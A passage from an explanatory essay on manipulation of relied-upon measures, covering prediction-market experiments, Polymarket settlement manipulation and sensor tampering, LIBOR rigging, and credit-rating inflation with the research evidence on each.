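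A trader with good private polling and a manipulator trying to create momentum may place identical orders. Other traders have to guess which one they are facing, as the second trader did in Chen and colleagues' model of hidden stakes. If they guess that the buyer knows something, they will leave the price alone or push it higher.

In the simulations in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, a large trader with a mistaken view moved the price in proportion to both the size of the mistake and the trader's share of all the money in the market. The distortion lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to change their minds. These results depend on assumptions about how people behave, but the effect of a trader's share matters in practice. Caps on older exchanges kept each trader's share small, whereas Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100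 million.

### When someone acts on the price

Most of these experiments test whether prices recover, but people manipulate prices to change a decision. The experiment on suspicion in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* also tracked the decisions made using the prices. Eight traders and four managers played each round, in which one of three possible states was true. Half of the traders learned that one of the other two states was false, and the rest learned that the other was false, so together they had enough information to identify the true state. After two minutes of trading, the managers looked at the prices and voted on a policy. The policy that matched the true state earned each manager 400 points, either of the other two lost them 400, and keeping the status quo earned 100. In some rounds, two of the traders would earn 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular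 wrong policy.

When everyone knew there were no manipulators, the highest price pointed to the true state in 93% of rounds, and managers voted with it 89% of the time. In other sessions, managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators. In the rounds without manipulators, the highest price was right 95% of the time, but managers followed it in only 76% of their votes. If each vote had decided the outcome, suspicion would have reduced managers' average earnings to 237 points, 37% less than the 374 they would have earned by always following the price.

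Real manipulators made the prices less accurate. The highest price was right in 75% of rounds when everyone knew that manipulators were present and in 68% when they were only a possibility. Expecting manipulation seems to have helped the other traders slightly, as Hanson and Oprea's argument requires. The experiment could not test the most interesting part of that argument, because nobody could enter the market or pay for better information.

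The managers added to the damage by often voting against the highest price. Even with manipulators present, following that price would have earned them more than leaving things as they were. Their actual votes earned them less than the 100 points they could have had by ignoring the market. They also missed a useful clue in the gap between the top two prices. When the highest price was at least four times the next highest, it was right in 25 of 28 rounds, even with manipulators in the market.

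When a decision depends on prices, traders who don't care about the decision can also be tempted to manipulate them. This can happen in a decision market, which is a set of prediction markets on the results of different options, used to choose among them. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers, choosing the one with the higher market price for finishing a project on time. The prices are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. One trader agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%.

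This trader can't profit in B's market, because the price there is already right. Buying A at 60% is a good bet, but it pays only if the manager hires A. The exchange cancels all trades on the developer who isn't hired, since nobody will find out how that developer would have done. So the trader buys A up to 70% and sells B until its price is below that. The manager then hires A, the exchange cancels the losing trades on B, and the trader expects a profit from having steered the manager to the weaker candidate.

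Teschner and colleagues tested whether people manipulate prices that drive a decision. They told almost 400 online participants how many black balls were in each of two urns, then had each person trade alone against an automated market on the chance of drawing a black ball. In some groups, the prices determined which urn the experimenters drew from. When manipulation was worthwhile and prices influenced the choice, the combined pricing error in the two markets was about six percentage points higher than when the experimenters drew from both urns, where it was about 33 points. Over all rounds, the worse urn finished with the higher price 22% of the time when the choice followed prices exactly, up from 17%. That is a small effect, given that manipulation paid about five times as much as honest trading on average.

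In a second experiment with 186 people, each participant traded alongside one other person. Teschner and colleagues found no sign of manipulation, but their data are too weak to support their conclusion that a single rival had eliminated it. They estimate that the error was 0.6 points lower when the decision followed prices, with a standard error of five points. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from about ten points lower to nine points higher, a range that includes the six-point increase from the first experiment. Even so, a rival may well discourage this kind of manipulation by making the outcome riskier.

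### The 2026 midterm elections

By the November 2026 congressional elections, prediction markets were attracting far more money and attention. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* reports that people were betting billions of dollars a week on Kalshi and Polymarket across all subjects. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) reports that live odds were spreading through news coverage and social media, and that experts feared people would try to sway the markets or trust the odds too much.

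Most of the individual markets were still thinly traded. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) counted 7,466 markets on congressional races by 10 August, compared with 463 for the whole 2024 cycle. Traders had bet $133 million, already more than the $92 million of 2024, but 95% of the money on Kalshi's races was in 50 of the 470 contests. On Polymarket, 87% of the congressional markets had attracted less than $10,000. Among the small markets that had current orders, a $100 bet would have moved the price by at least five cents in 69%.

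That figure measures the immediate effect of a bet, not how long it would last. In Rasooly and Rozzi's quietest markets, prices moved back by only 19% of a five-point push in a week, although Manifold sets its prices differently and a congressional race may attract more interested traders. More money also enters markets as an election approaches. In 2024, only 8% of the eventual total had arrived by the same point in August. But a campaign that wants to impress donors needs good odds well before election day, while its market is still thin.

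False information can also move a price. In August a made-up company called Median Strategies released fake polls on the Los Angeles mayor's race and on elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. Several news organisations reported the figures as genuine, and Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, shared a poll that showed her ahead. Many people assumed someone was rigging the betting. According to Michigan Public, the 21-year-old behind the polls called them a social experiment and denied placing any bets. Kalshi found no bets on the pollster's account, and a Polymarket employee said the pollster did not appear to have an account there. Polymarket's overseas site allows anonymous trading, so its records could not rule out a bet under another identity.

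Kalshi says its markets "barely reacted" to the fake polls, and offers this as proof that traders filter out false information. It also says that when someone bet more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, the odds moved for only nine seconds. If that is right, traders in a busy market corrected the price impressively fast. But Kalshi has an obvious interest in the finding. The finding also concerns one closely watched race, where traders had both money and knowledge, so it is weak evidence about a market on a House seat with 40 bettors.

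Prediction markets had a mixed record for accuracy in 2026. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal on big surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. In November, Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) credited the markets with getting the overall result right, and Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, found that they had largely outperformed late polls at picking the winners of several key races. A New York Times analysis of the whole campaign, reported in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that markets did no better than conventional election forecasts for most of the race and pulled ahead only near election day, when polls and forecasts were out of date.

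These comparisons can't show how much manipulation took place. A candidate whose price rises from 20% to 25% is still the underdog, so a count of correctly picked winners would stay the same. Detecting the manipulation would require records like Intrade's, which show who traded, at what price and how the price moved afterwards.

It is also unclear whether odds change how people vote or donate, a question that *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (January 2026) calls empirically unresolved. The closest evidence concerns polls. Rothschild and Sethi cite an experiment in which more than 23,000 Dutch voters saw genuine polling figures. A party's level of support made no significant difference to how people intended to vote, but presenting the same figures as a recent rise increased support for the party. If odds work the same way, a manipulator would gain more from a visible jump than from a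 steady high price, and a jump is easy to produce in a thin market.

Betting odds have already influenced how some people see an election result. Levy reports that while officials were counting votes in the Los Angeles primary, online influencers accused them of cheating Pratt out of a place in the runoff, citing betting markets that had favoured Pratt to finish second.

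## What happens when it is cheaper to tamper with the result?

Traders push a manipulated price back because they expect the contract to pay out according to what really happens. In the flood example, a hydrologist who knows that a severe flood is unlikely can sell contracts at 60 cents and will usually keep the money. But if the contractor has bribed a technician to make the bridge gauge read above six metres, the contract will pay €1 without a flood, and the hydrologist will lose 40 cents on each one. Because the payout now justifies a high price, traders who know about the bribe will buy and push the price up.

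Heavy trading may even make this problem worse, because someone who controls the gauge can place bigger bets in a busy market.

### Traders who can influence the event

Hanson's automated trader pays people as much for causing an event as for predicting it. Suppose the liquidity parameter b is $10,000 and the price is 0.5. Someone who learns that the event is certain, or makes it certain, can buy until the price is almost 1 and make up to $6,931. A trader who can only raise the chance from 50% to 60% expects to earn $201 from the market, while one who can raise it to 90% expects $3,681.

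Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, model two people who can bet on an outcome and then take actions that help decide it, though one of them may not trade. The model has two kinds of equilibrium, depending on what the participants believe. In one, prices reveal the outcome that the traders' private information implies. In the other, the participants effectively collude, and prices don't reveal this information. For example, two judges who have both bet on a high score for a gymnast can award high marks whatever they thought of the performance.

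### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

The best evidence of traders tampering with results comes from *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu. On 12 February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price ends a five-minute period no lower than it started. A new period begins every five minutes, day and night. Until August, the payout depended on a single price at the end of the period, taken from a feed that combines prices from many exchanges. A large order on Binance, the biggest exchange, can still move the combined price, because traders who exploit price gaps keep the exchanges' prices within a few hundredths of a percent of each other.

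The launch was a natural experiment on whether manipulation follows reliance, because Bitcoin's price at certain moments suddenly mattered to many more people.

Dai, Jia and Yu compared trading on Binance in the eight weeks after the launch with 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket offered any contracts of this type. They measured order flow, the gap between how much traders bought and how much they sold. Order flow was about 50% higher in the last ten seconds of each period than in the rest of the period. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of periods when the contract was still close to even, priced between 40 and 60 cents, with ten seconds left.

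Bitcoin's price also partly reversed within ten seconds of the close, undoing about a quarter of its final move in the near-even periods and a tenth in the others. There was no such reversal before the launch. Price moves driven by real news would have lasted longer.

A manipulator who bets on whether Bitcoin will rise or fall may need to move its price only slightly to win, even though far more money is traded in Bitcoin than in the bets. In a typical period, people traded $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance and about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket. The manipulator only has to get the price across its starting level at the end of the period, and in half of all periods Bitcoin finished within 0.066% of that level.

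To see whether late trading changed results, Dai, Jia and Yu selected the 10% of periods in which order flow in the last ten seconds was largest relative to earlier in the same period. In these 1,613 periods, the final flow was at least 16 times the typical ten-second flow. Such periods were more common when trading was thin, and 44% of them fell at weekends, compared with 27% of other periods.

| Market's chance for the favourite, ten seconds before the close | How often the underdog won after a burst in its favour | How often it won in other periods |
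|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 65% | 41% |
| 60–70% | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80% | 54% | 18% |
| 80–90% | 54% | 9% |
| 90–100% | 34% | 1% |

A large order placed for innocent reasons could also turn an underdog into a winner, so these figures show how much late orders mattered but not why people placed them. The bursts appeared suddenly after the launch, which is better evidence of motive.

In the paper's model, manipulation costs ordinary traders money even when they never deal with a manipulator. Bitcoin dealers suspect that a late purchase comes from a manipulator, so they raise their prices less in response. As a result, some contracts that would have paid out after a genuine late purchase don't, because the bitcoin price stays just below the required level. In one numerical example, a contract that costs 50 cents pays out only 47% of the time.

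### Who made the money?

Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, which shows the profits of every account, or wallet, but not its owner's name. Dai, Jia and Yu labelled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the periods with large bursts and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. Together they made $8.2 million in those periods and about $90,000 in all the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the burst periods. Market makers, who earn money by constantly offering to buy and sell, lost the other $0.6 million.

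This method can't prove that any particular wallet belonged to a manipulator. It selects wallets for their profits, so the group was bound to look profitable in the burst periods. Breaking even elsewhere doesn't rule out luck, because people who won one set of bets by luck would be expected to do no better than average on another. Some winners may have just reacted quickly when Bitcoin moved. The wallet records also don't show who placed the orders on Binance, so they can't link a bet to the burst that made it profitable. Dai, Jia and Yu acknowledge that they inferred manipulation from profits and did not observe anyone's intent.

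Hedging is the main innocent explanation for the bursts. A market maker who has sold contracts on Bitcoin going up will lose money if it does, and can buy Bitcoin to offset the risk. The paper gives two reasons to doubt this explanation. When one side has a 90% chance or better, a small move in Bitcoin barely changes the contract's value, so there is little to hedge. Yet bursts against the favourite overturned about a third of these contracts. Market makers also built up their risk throughout the period, but the matching Bitcoin purchases appeared only at the end.

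The argument is weaker for contracts that are still close to even. A tiny move in the last few seconds can decide their whole payout, so market makers have a reason to hedge late, and this hedging could account for some of the trading in these periods.

### Settling on an average

Bloomberg reported on the first version of the paper in mid-July 2026, and two weeks later Polymarket announced a new settlement rule. Since 14 August, the five-minute contract has compared the average price over 60 seconds at the start with the average over 60 seconds at the end.

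Suppose Bitcoin must reach $100,000 for the contract to pay, and the price has been $99,970 for the last minute. Under the old rule, a manipulator had to raise the price by $30 for an instant. The new rule uses a 60-second average, so a $30 rise that lasts ten seconds adds only $5. To lift the average by $30 in those ten seconds, the manipulator has to raise the price by $180. This costs 36 times as much if the cost of a push grows with the square of its size, as it does for small pushes in Hanson's market. The manipulator could instead hold the price up by $30 for the whole minute while other traders sell.

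Dai, Jia and Yu compared the 79 days before the switch to averaging with the first 79 days under the 60-second rule. In the earlier period, their test identified 921 wallets that had together made $7.4 million from periods with large late bursts. In the later period, the same wallets made about $8,000 from such periods. Some of that fall was to be expected, because a group chosen for its past winnings will include some lucky traders, and only 323 of the wallets were still trading.

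The effect of the bursts is more convincing evidence because it does not depend on selecting winners. Before the change, a burst against a favourite with at least a 90% chance succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 0.7% in other periods. After the change, the figures were 2.5% and 2.0%. Late trading also stopped concentrating in near-even contracts, and there was little sign that manipulators spread their orders over the full minute instead.

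Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract also settled on a single price, but it was largely free of manipulation even before the change. After its launch in October 2025, order flow in the last ten seconds rose by only about 7%, and prices did not reverse afterwards. The paper's explanation is that Bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price, so a late push is less likely to decide the result.

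A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the reason. If prices move randomly, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time. Tripling the period therefore makes the price about 42% less likely to finish within a small, fixed distance of where it began. If late trading fell in proportion, a 50% jump would shrink to about 29%, still far above 7%. The fifteen-minute figures also come from the months before the five-minute contract existed, when fewer traders may have known the trick.

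### The temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport

Tampering can be much cheaper when a contract depends on a single instrument. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that temperature readings in the Paris weather case jumped suddenly by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on 15 April. On the second day, the reading reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity dropped sharply. An analysis cited in NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) found no such spike at any other weather station in the area.

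People had bet about $1.4 million on the two days' temperatures. One account staked $119 on the second day and made a profit of $21,398, so it paid an average of about half a cent for each contract that returned $1. That price implied a chance of about 1 in 180, which may have been a sensible forecast of the weather alone on a cooling spring evening.

Météo-France told DL News that it based its complaint to the police on physical findings on one of its instruments and an analysis of the data. People online speculated about a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. When NPR covered the case in late April, the police were still investigating and nobody had proved that the account's owner was involved. In July the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*), but that order does not establish what happened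 at the airport.

On 19 April Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to a sensor at Le Bourget, another airport near the city. A would-be manipulator still needs to tamper with only one instrument. Using the middle reading from three stations would be safer, because one false reading could not push the result above the higher of the two genuine ones.

False readings can also harm people who never placed a bet. Pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the airport's weather data for take-offs and landings. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the strange readings, told Insurance Journal that mistakes in the data could be dangerous. The tampering was easier to spot because insurance payouts also depended on conditions at the airport. Hallali's firm certifies those insurance policies, so he was watching closely.

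### Pressure on the people who report results

Some contracts depend on a person's account of what happened. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes one case. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had landed on open ground near Beit Shemesh without hurting anyone. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the contract's rules excluded missiles that Israel had intercepted. Changing the report to say that only debris had fallen would have helped those who had bet against a strike.

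Strangers first asked Fabian politely for a correction. Someone then circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree to one, and an acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of his winnings to persuade Fabian. In later messages, people threatened Fabian's life, gave details about his family, offered him money and said his report would cost them $900,000. Fabian kept the report unchanged and went to the police. Washington Post reporters, whose article ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), had seen one of the threats. Polymarket condemned the harassment and said it had banned the accounts involved.

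Four months earlier, someone had altered a map of the war in Ukraine that Polymarket used to settle bets. The Institute for the Study of War, the Washington think tank that publishes the map, confirms in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) that someone made the unauthorised edit on the night of 15–16 November and that the institute removed it by morning. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* connects the edit to a contract on whether Russia would capture the city of Myrnohrad. Traders had put $1.3 million into that market, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*.

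Much about the episode remains uncertain. 404 Media says the map showed the false advance by 10:48 UTC on 15 November, many hours before the night named in the institute's statement. The statement does not mention betting. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired a staff member, but the institute did not confirm this. The editor's motive is unknown.

Under the rules of a similar Polymarket contract, *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21*, Russia counted as having captured an intersection if any part of it was shaded red on the map by the deadline, even if Russia later lost it. A false advance that appeared only briefly might therefore be enough to decide the bet, much as a Bitcoin manipulator once needed to move the price only for an instant. The institute now adds a note to its map while staff are editing it and another when the day's version is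 final. A contract that waited for the final version would give staff time to catch mistakes.

Neither Fabian nor the institute had agreed to settle bets, and the institute has strongly objected to this use of its maps. Polymarket benefits from their work, while they have to deal with the pressure.

Polymarket also lets holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on disputed results, with more votes for those who hold more tokens. Voters on the losing side lose a small part of the tokens they have committed. It therefore pays to vote with the expected majority, even if it is wrong, and voters may also have bets on the result. In March 2025 token holders decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two governments did not sign one until 30 April. Polymarket acknowledged that the vote went against its own clarification of the rules but refused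 refunds. Some traders accused large token holders of voting to win their own bets, but nobody has proved this.

### LIBOR

Banks manipulated a much more important settlement source for years. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was meant to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another, and it determined payments on hundreds of trillions of dollars of loans and other contracts. Every working day, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it thought it could borrow, whether or not it had borrowed anything. When the dollar panel had 16 banks, dollar LIBOR was the average of the middle eight answers.

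Dropping extreme answers limited the damage but did not prevent it. Suppose the honest answers run from 3.00% to 3.15% in steps of 0.01 percentage points, so the middle eight average 3.075%. A bank whose honest answer is 3.04% submits 3.50%. The calculation excludes that answer, but another bank's 3.12% moves into the middle group and the average rises to 3.085%. On $10 billion of three-month contracts, that increase is worth about $250,000.

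Regulators found that traders at Barclays had asked the colleagues who submitted its rates for figures that would help their bets. During the financial crisis, Barclays also understated its borrowing costs so that it would not look short of money. In June 2012 it agreed to pay about $450 million to American and British authorities. Several other banks later settled too, bringing the industry's total to about $9 billion.

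Convicting individuals was harder, partly because each submission was an opinion about a loan that might never take place. In January 2022 an American appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not shown that the bank was unable to borrow at the rates it submitted. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader who had spent more than five years in prison. The trial judge had told the jury that a submission influenced by trading interests could not be honest, when the jury should have decided that question. The court added that there was enough evidence for a properly instructed jury to convict.

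Even honest banks often had little to base their answers on. Andrew Bailey, then head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, said in 2017 that for one version of LIBOR the panel banks had made only 15 relevant loans in all of 2016. Most versions of LIBOR ended in December 2021, and banks stopped submitting dollar rates in June 2023. The main American and British replacements, SOFR and SONIA, are based on real overnight loans, which are secured by US government debt for SOFR and unsecured for SONIA.

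Basing a benchmark on real transactions doesn't by itself prevent manipulation, since the Bitcoin price that traders manipulated also came from real trades. SOFR is harder to manipulate because it is the median rate on loans that often total more than $1 trillion a day. Many contracts also average it over the whole period of a loan. If someone raised the rate by 0.09 percentage points for one day, a 90-day average would rise by only 0.001 percentage points.

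## How did reliance on credit ratings affect their accuracy?

Bias in credit ratings comes mainly from capture, since the company whose bond is being rated pays the agency's fee and can take its business elsewhere. A high grade saves the company interest. The agency usually has no direct financial stake in the grade, unlike the banks that set LIBOR, which could profit from the rates they submitted.

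### How a grade came to be worth money

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let investors share ratings without paying for them. Under this issuer-pays model, S&P could charge up to $425,000 to rate a $1 billion corporate bond at its 2008 prices.

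Meanwhile, regulators were writing ratings into law. In 1975 they used ratings to set capital requirements for stockbrokers, and by the end of the century ratings appeared in hundreds of rules on banking, insurance, pensions and property, according to Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business*. Many investors could buy only investment-grade debt, meaning debt rated BBB− or better.

US bank capital rules show what a grade could be worth. Banks had to fund part of their assets with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The basic requirement was 8% of an asset's value multiplied by a risk weight. From January 2002, as OCC (2001), the national bank regulator, announced, the weight for a security backed by a pool of loans could depend on its rating. FindLaw's *U. S. Bank Regulators Propose Revised Risk-Based Capital Rules* lists the weights,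 which imply these requirements for a $100 million security:

| Rating | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A | 50% | $4 million |
| BBB | 100% | $8 million |
| BB | 200% | $16 million |

A bank needed $6.4 million less capital to hold the security if it was rated AA instead of BBB. If capital cost the bank ten percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the higher rating saved it $640,000 a year. The capital requirement was the same for AAA and AA securities, but it doubled when a rating dropped one step from A− to BBB+.

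Rules like this also give the buyer less reason to want an accurate rating. Traders can profit by correcting a wrong price, but the borrower, the agency and the bank can all gain from a generous grade. Much of the extra risk falls on the bank's creditors and on taxpayers, who take no part in the sale.

### Shopping and catering

In ratings shopping, a borrower asks several agencies for an opinion and publishes the most favorable one. The published rating can therefore be flattering even if every agency is honest. A customer might similarly try several AI models and keep the most convenient answer.

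Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, show why choosing the best of several ratings matters more for complicated products. If two agencies make independent, unbiased errors of typically one notch (one step on the scale, such as A− to A), the better of their two ratings will be 0.56 notches too high on average. The best of three will be 0.85 notches too high. Doubling the errors doubles the bias, so complexity can inflate the ratings that investors see even if no agency changes its standards. Investors will overpay unless they understand this selection and allow for it.

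In catering, the agency itself loosens its standards to win or keep business. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model an agency that earns its fee only if the borrower likes the rating enough to buy it. The agency's analysis suggests that an investment is bad. It will still call it good if

fee > chance the analysis is right × chance a bad investment defaults × cost to the agency's reputation.

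For example, an agency might charge a $500,000 fee and have analysis that is right 80% of the time. If bad investments default 10% of the time, the agency stays honest only if a default after a good rating would cost it at least $6.25 million in future business. In a boom, when only 2% of bad investments default, that figure rises to $31.25 million. The model therefore predicts more inflated ratings in good times, especially as there may also be more trusting investors then and agencies can charge more for a high rating.

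A second agency adds information but also gives the borrower another chance to shop for a favorable rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, investors and borrowers together are often better off with only one agency.

Agencies have long replied that their reputation is worth more than any client. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) finds that this argument works only if enough of an agency's income comes from activities other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings when its reputation is good enough. Its inflated ratings are easy to sell because investors trust it.

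In both models, ratings become inflated even without regulation. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) adds rules that tie investors' capital requirements to ratings. Without such rules, an agency that gave everyone a top grade would soon be unable to sell its ratings, because investors would learn nothing from them. With the rules, a top grade still lowers the capital requirement for investors who buy the debt, so borrowers will pay for it even if it contains no information. A small increase in this regulatory benefit can make ratings more or less informative, depending on the mix of borrowers. If the benefit is large enough, the agency stops investigating borrowers and sells top grades only for the regulatory benefit they bring.

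One limit on manipulation in Goldstein and Guembel's model is that managers can ignore a harmful share price. Banks don't have that option when ratings determine how much capital they must hold.

### Do ratings follow the money?

S&P began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1974. Moody's already did so and rated the same bonds, so comparing the two agencies is a simple way to test the effect of the change. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher before the change. Afterwards, S&P's rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only among bonds that probably brought in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. It was worth about $51,000 a year in lower interest to the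 average issuer, in 1974 dollars.

However, higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. An issuer that pays an agency may also give it confidential information. *The Impact of Issuer-Pay on Corporate Bond Rating Properties* finds that after agencies started charging issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. The 1974 switch to charging issuers may therefore have given borrowers more bargaining power and analysts better information.

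Becker and Milbourn found that S&P and Moody's gave higher corporate bond ratings in industries where Fitch, a smaller agency competing for the same clients, gained more market share. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. An increase of 14 percentage points in its share was associated with a rating one notch higher for about one firm in five, or one in nine when comparing the same firm's ratings at different times. The difference in ratings was larger for firms with more debt, which had more reason to care about their ratings.

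The ratings also became less useful for predicting default. S&P's speculative-grade firms (those rated below BBB−) were 7.7 times as likely as its investment-grade firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Companies' accounts predicted default equally well in both conditions, so the firms had not become harder to judge. Shopping can't easily explain the pattern either, because S&P and Moody's rated almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer paid.

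Fitch did not enter industries at random, so differences between industries could explain any link between its market share and ratings. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), Bae, Kang and Wang found no such link once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries.

Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, test more directly whether bias grows with a client's stake, using loans whose interest rate depends by contract on the borrower's rating. Disney took out a $2.25 billion credit line of this kind in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would not have changed its interest rate, but one from A to A− would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. Across the loans, the median cost of a downgrade was $520,000 a year.

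When the cost of a downgrade to the client rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter fell by 0.67 percentage points (26%), from an average of roughly 2.6% to 1.9%. When agencies did downgrade, they took longer if it would cost the client more. The effect was stronger when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate, especially for clients that could bring the agency more profit.

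Herpfer and Maturana tested several innocent explanations for the agencies' reluctance to downgrade. The pattern appears even within a single loan, whose terms were fixed at the start, so it doesn't just reflect confident companies choosing contracts that punish downgrades. The agencies were just as reluctant when a collapse in commodity prices made the bad news obvious to everyone, so companies hiding bad news doesn't explain it either. The companies that were spared also didn't do better later, though they should have if the agencies had privately known of good news.

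Experienced lenders seem to have understood the problem. Banks set their interest margin over the benchmark rate about 6% higher when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. They were also more likely to sell such loans, often to funds that demanded less compensation for the risk.

The evidence on cutoffs is mixed. In the loans Herpfer and Maturana studied, the bias follows the steps in each contract, as the cutoff argument predicts, and it isn't confined to companies about to lose investment grade. But Becker and Milbourn cite research by Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann that found no sign that Fitch gave especially high ratings at the boundary of investment grade, where a third opinion could be most valuable.

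### Building AAA securities

Ratings had the most influence on products designed to obtain them. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of loans, bonds or other securities, and investors buy claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs losses first, so a pool of mediocre debts can support a large AAA tranche as long as too many of the debts don't default together. AAA tranches made up 84% of the rated value of CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, while only 12% of corporate debt by value was rated AAA.

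*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses data on 916 CDOs from one of the three big rating agencies to compare the size of the AAA tranche the agency approved with the size its own risk model supported. In the average CDO, the model supported an AAA tranche of 63.4% of the total, but the agency approved 75.5%. The agency adjusted the size upward in 84% of cases.

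The agency made the largest adjustments to deals for which the model supported the smallest AAA shares. In the bottom fifth of deals, the model supported an average AAA share of 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. In the top fifth, where the model supported 85.3%, the average adjustment was close to zero.

Analysts can have good reasons to adjust a model's result, and the agencies mentioned the experience of the CDO's manager, insurance and access to emergency funds, but these factors explained almost none of the adjustments. The AAA tranches of the deals with the largest adjustments later suffered more downgrades, even after Griffin and Tang allowed for the type of CDO and the year of issue. If the adjustments had reflected sound judgement, those deals should have held up at least as well as the others.

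Griffin and Tang also found that the agency had relaxed its definition of AAA. Before April 2007, 92% of the tranches it rated AAA met only its published limit on default risk for AA. After that date, it applied the AAA limit to most new deals but kept using the looser one in its follow-up reports on old deals. If its analysts had changed their minds about what AAA meant, they would presumably have applied the new standard to both. Griffin and Tang estimated that the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB if the agency had followed its model and its published limits. Bank capital rules required five times as much capital for a BBB security as for an AAA one.

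CDO ratings can also help distinguish shopping from catering. If borrowers only shop among honest agencies, AAA tranches approved by both S&P and Moody's should be safer than those approved by just one. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that tranches with both approvals defaulted more often. The two agencies often disagreed about how risky the underlying debts were and how likely they were to default together, yet they usually approved AAA tranches of identical size. Each agency exceeded its own model's result by more when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. That looks like catering, although shopping probably played a part too. Griffin and Tang mention other research which found that CDOs from 2005 to 2007 with several ratings had fewer downgrades, as shopping would predict.

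### How much of the failure was honest error?

Many AAA ratings collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that grade. By July 2009, only 37% of the original AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's CDO data were still AAA, and 31% had fallen to CC, near the bottom of the scale.

Private mortgage securities that pooled home loans directly and were rated AAA lost much less than the downgrades suggest. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that they had lost an average of 2.3% of their value to missed payments by the end of 2013, which is still far too much for AAA debt.

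The agencies' main defence is that they made the same mistake as almost everyone else. Their models relied on data from a period when house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide, and so underestimated how many mortgages might default at the same time.

A small error in estimating how likely mortgages are to default together can make an AAA rating badly wrong. For example, a pool might hold 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and have a top tranche that loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss on the tranche is about 1 in 50 million. But there might instead be a 5% chance of a national housing slump in which each mortgage has a 30% chance of default, with slightly lower risk in normal times, so that each mortgage's overall chance of default is still 5%. The chance of a loss on the tranche is then about 1 in 20. An analyst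 who assumed independence would greatly underestimate this risk, even with the correct default probability for every mortgage.

Griffin and Tang's figures for different kinds of CDO support this explanation, although they do not put them to this use.

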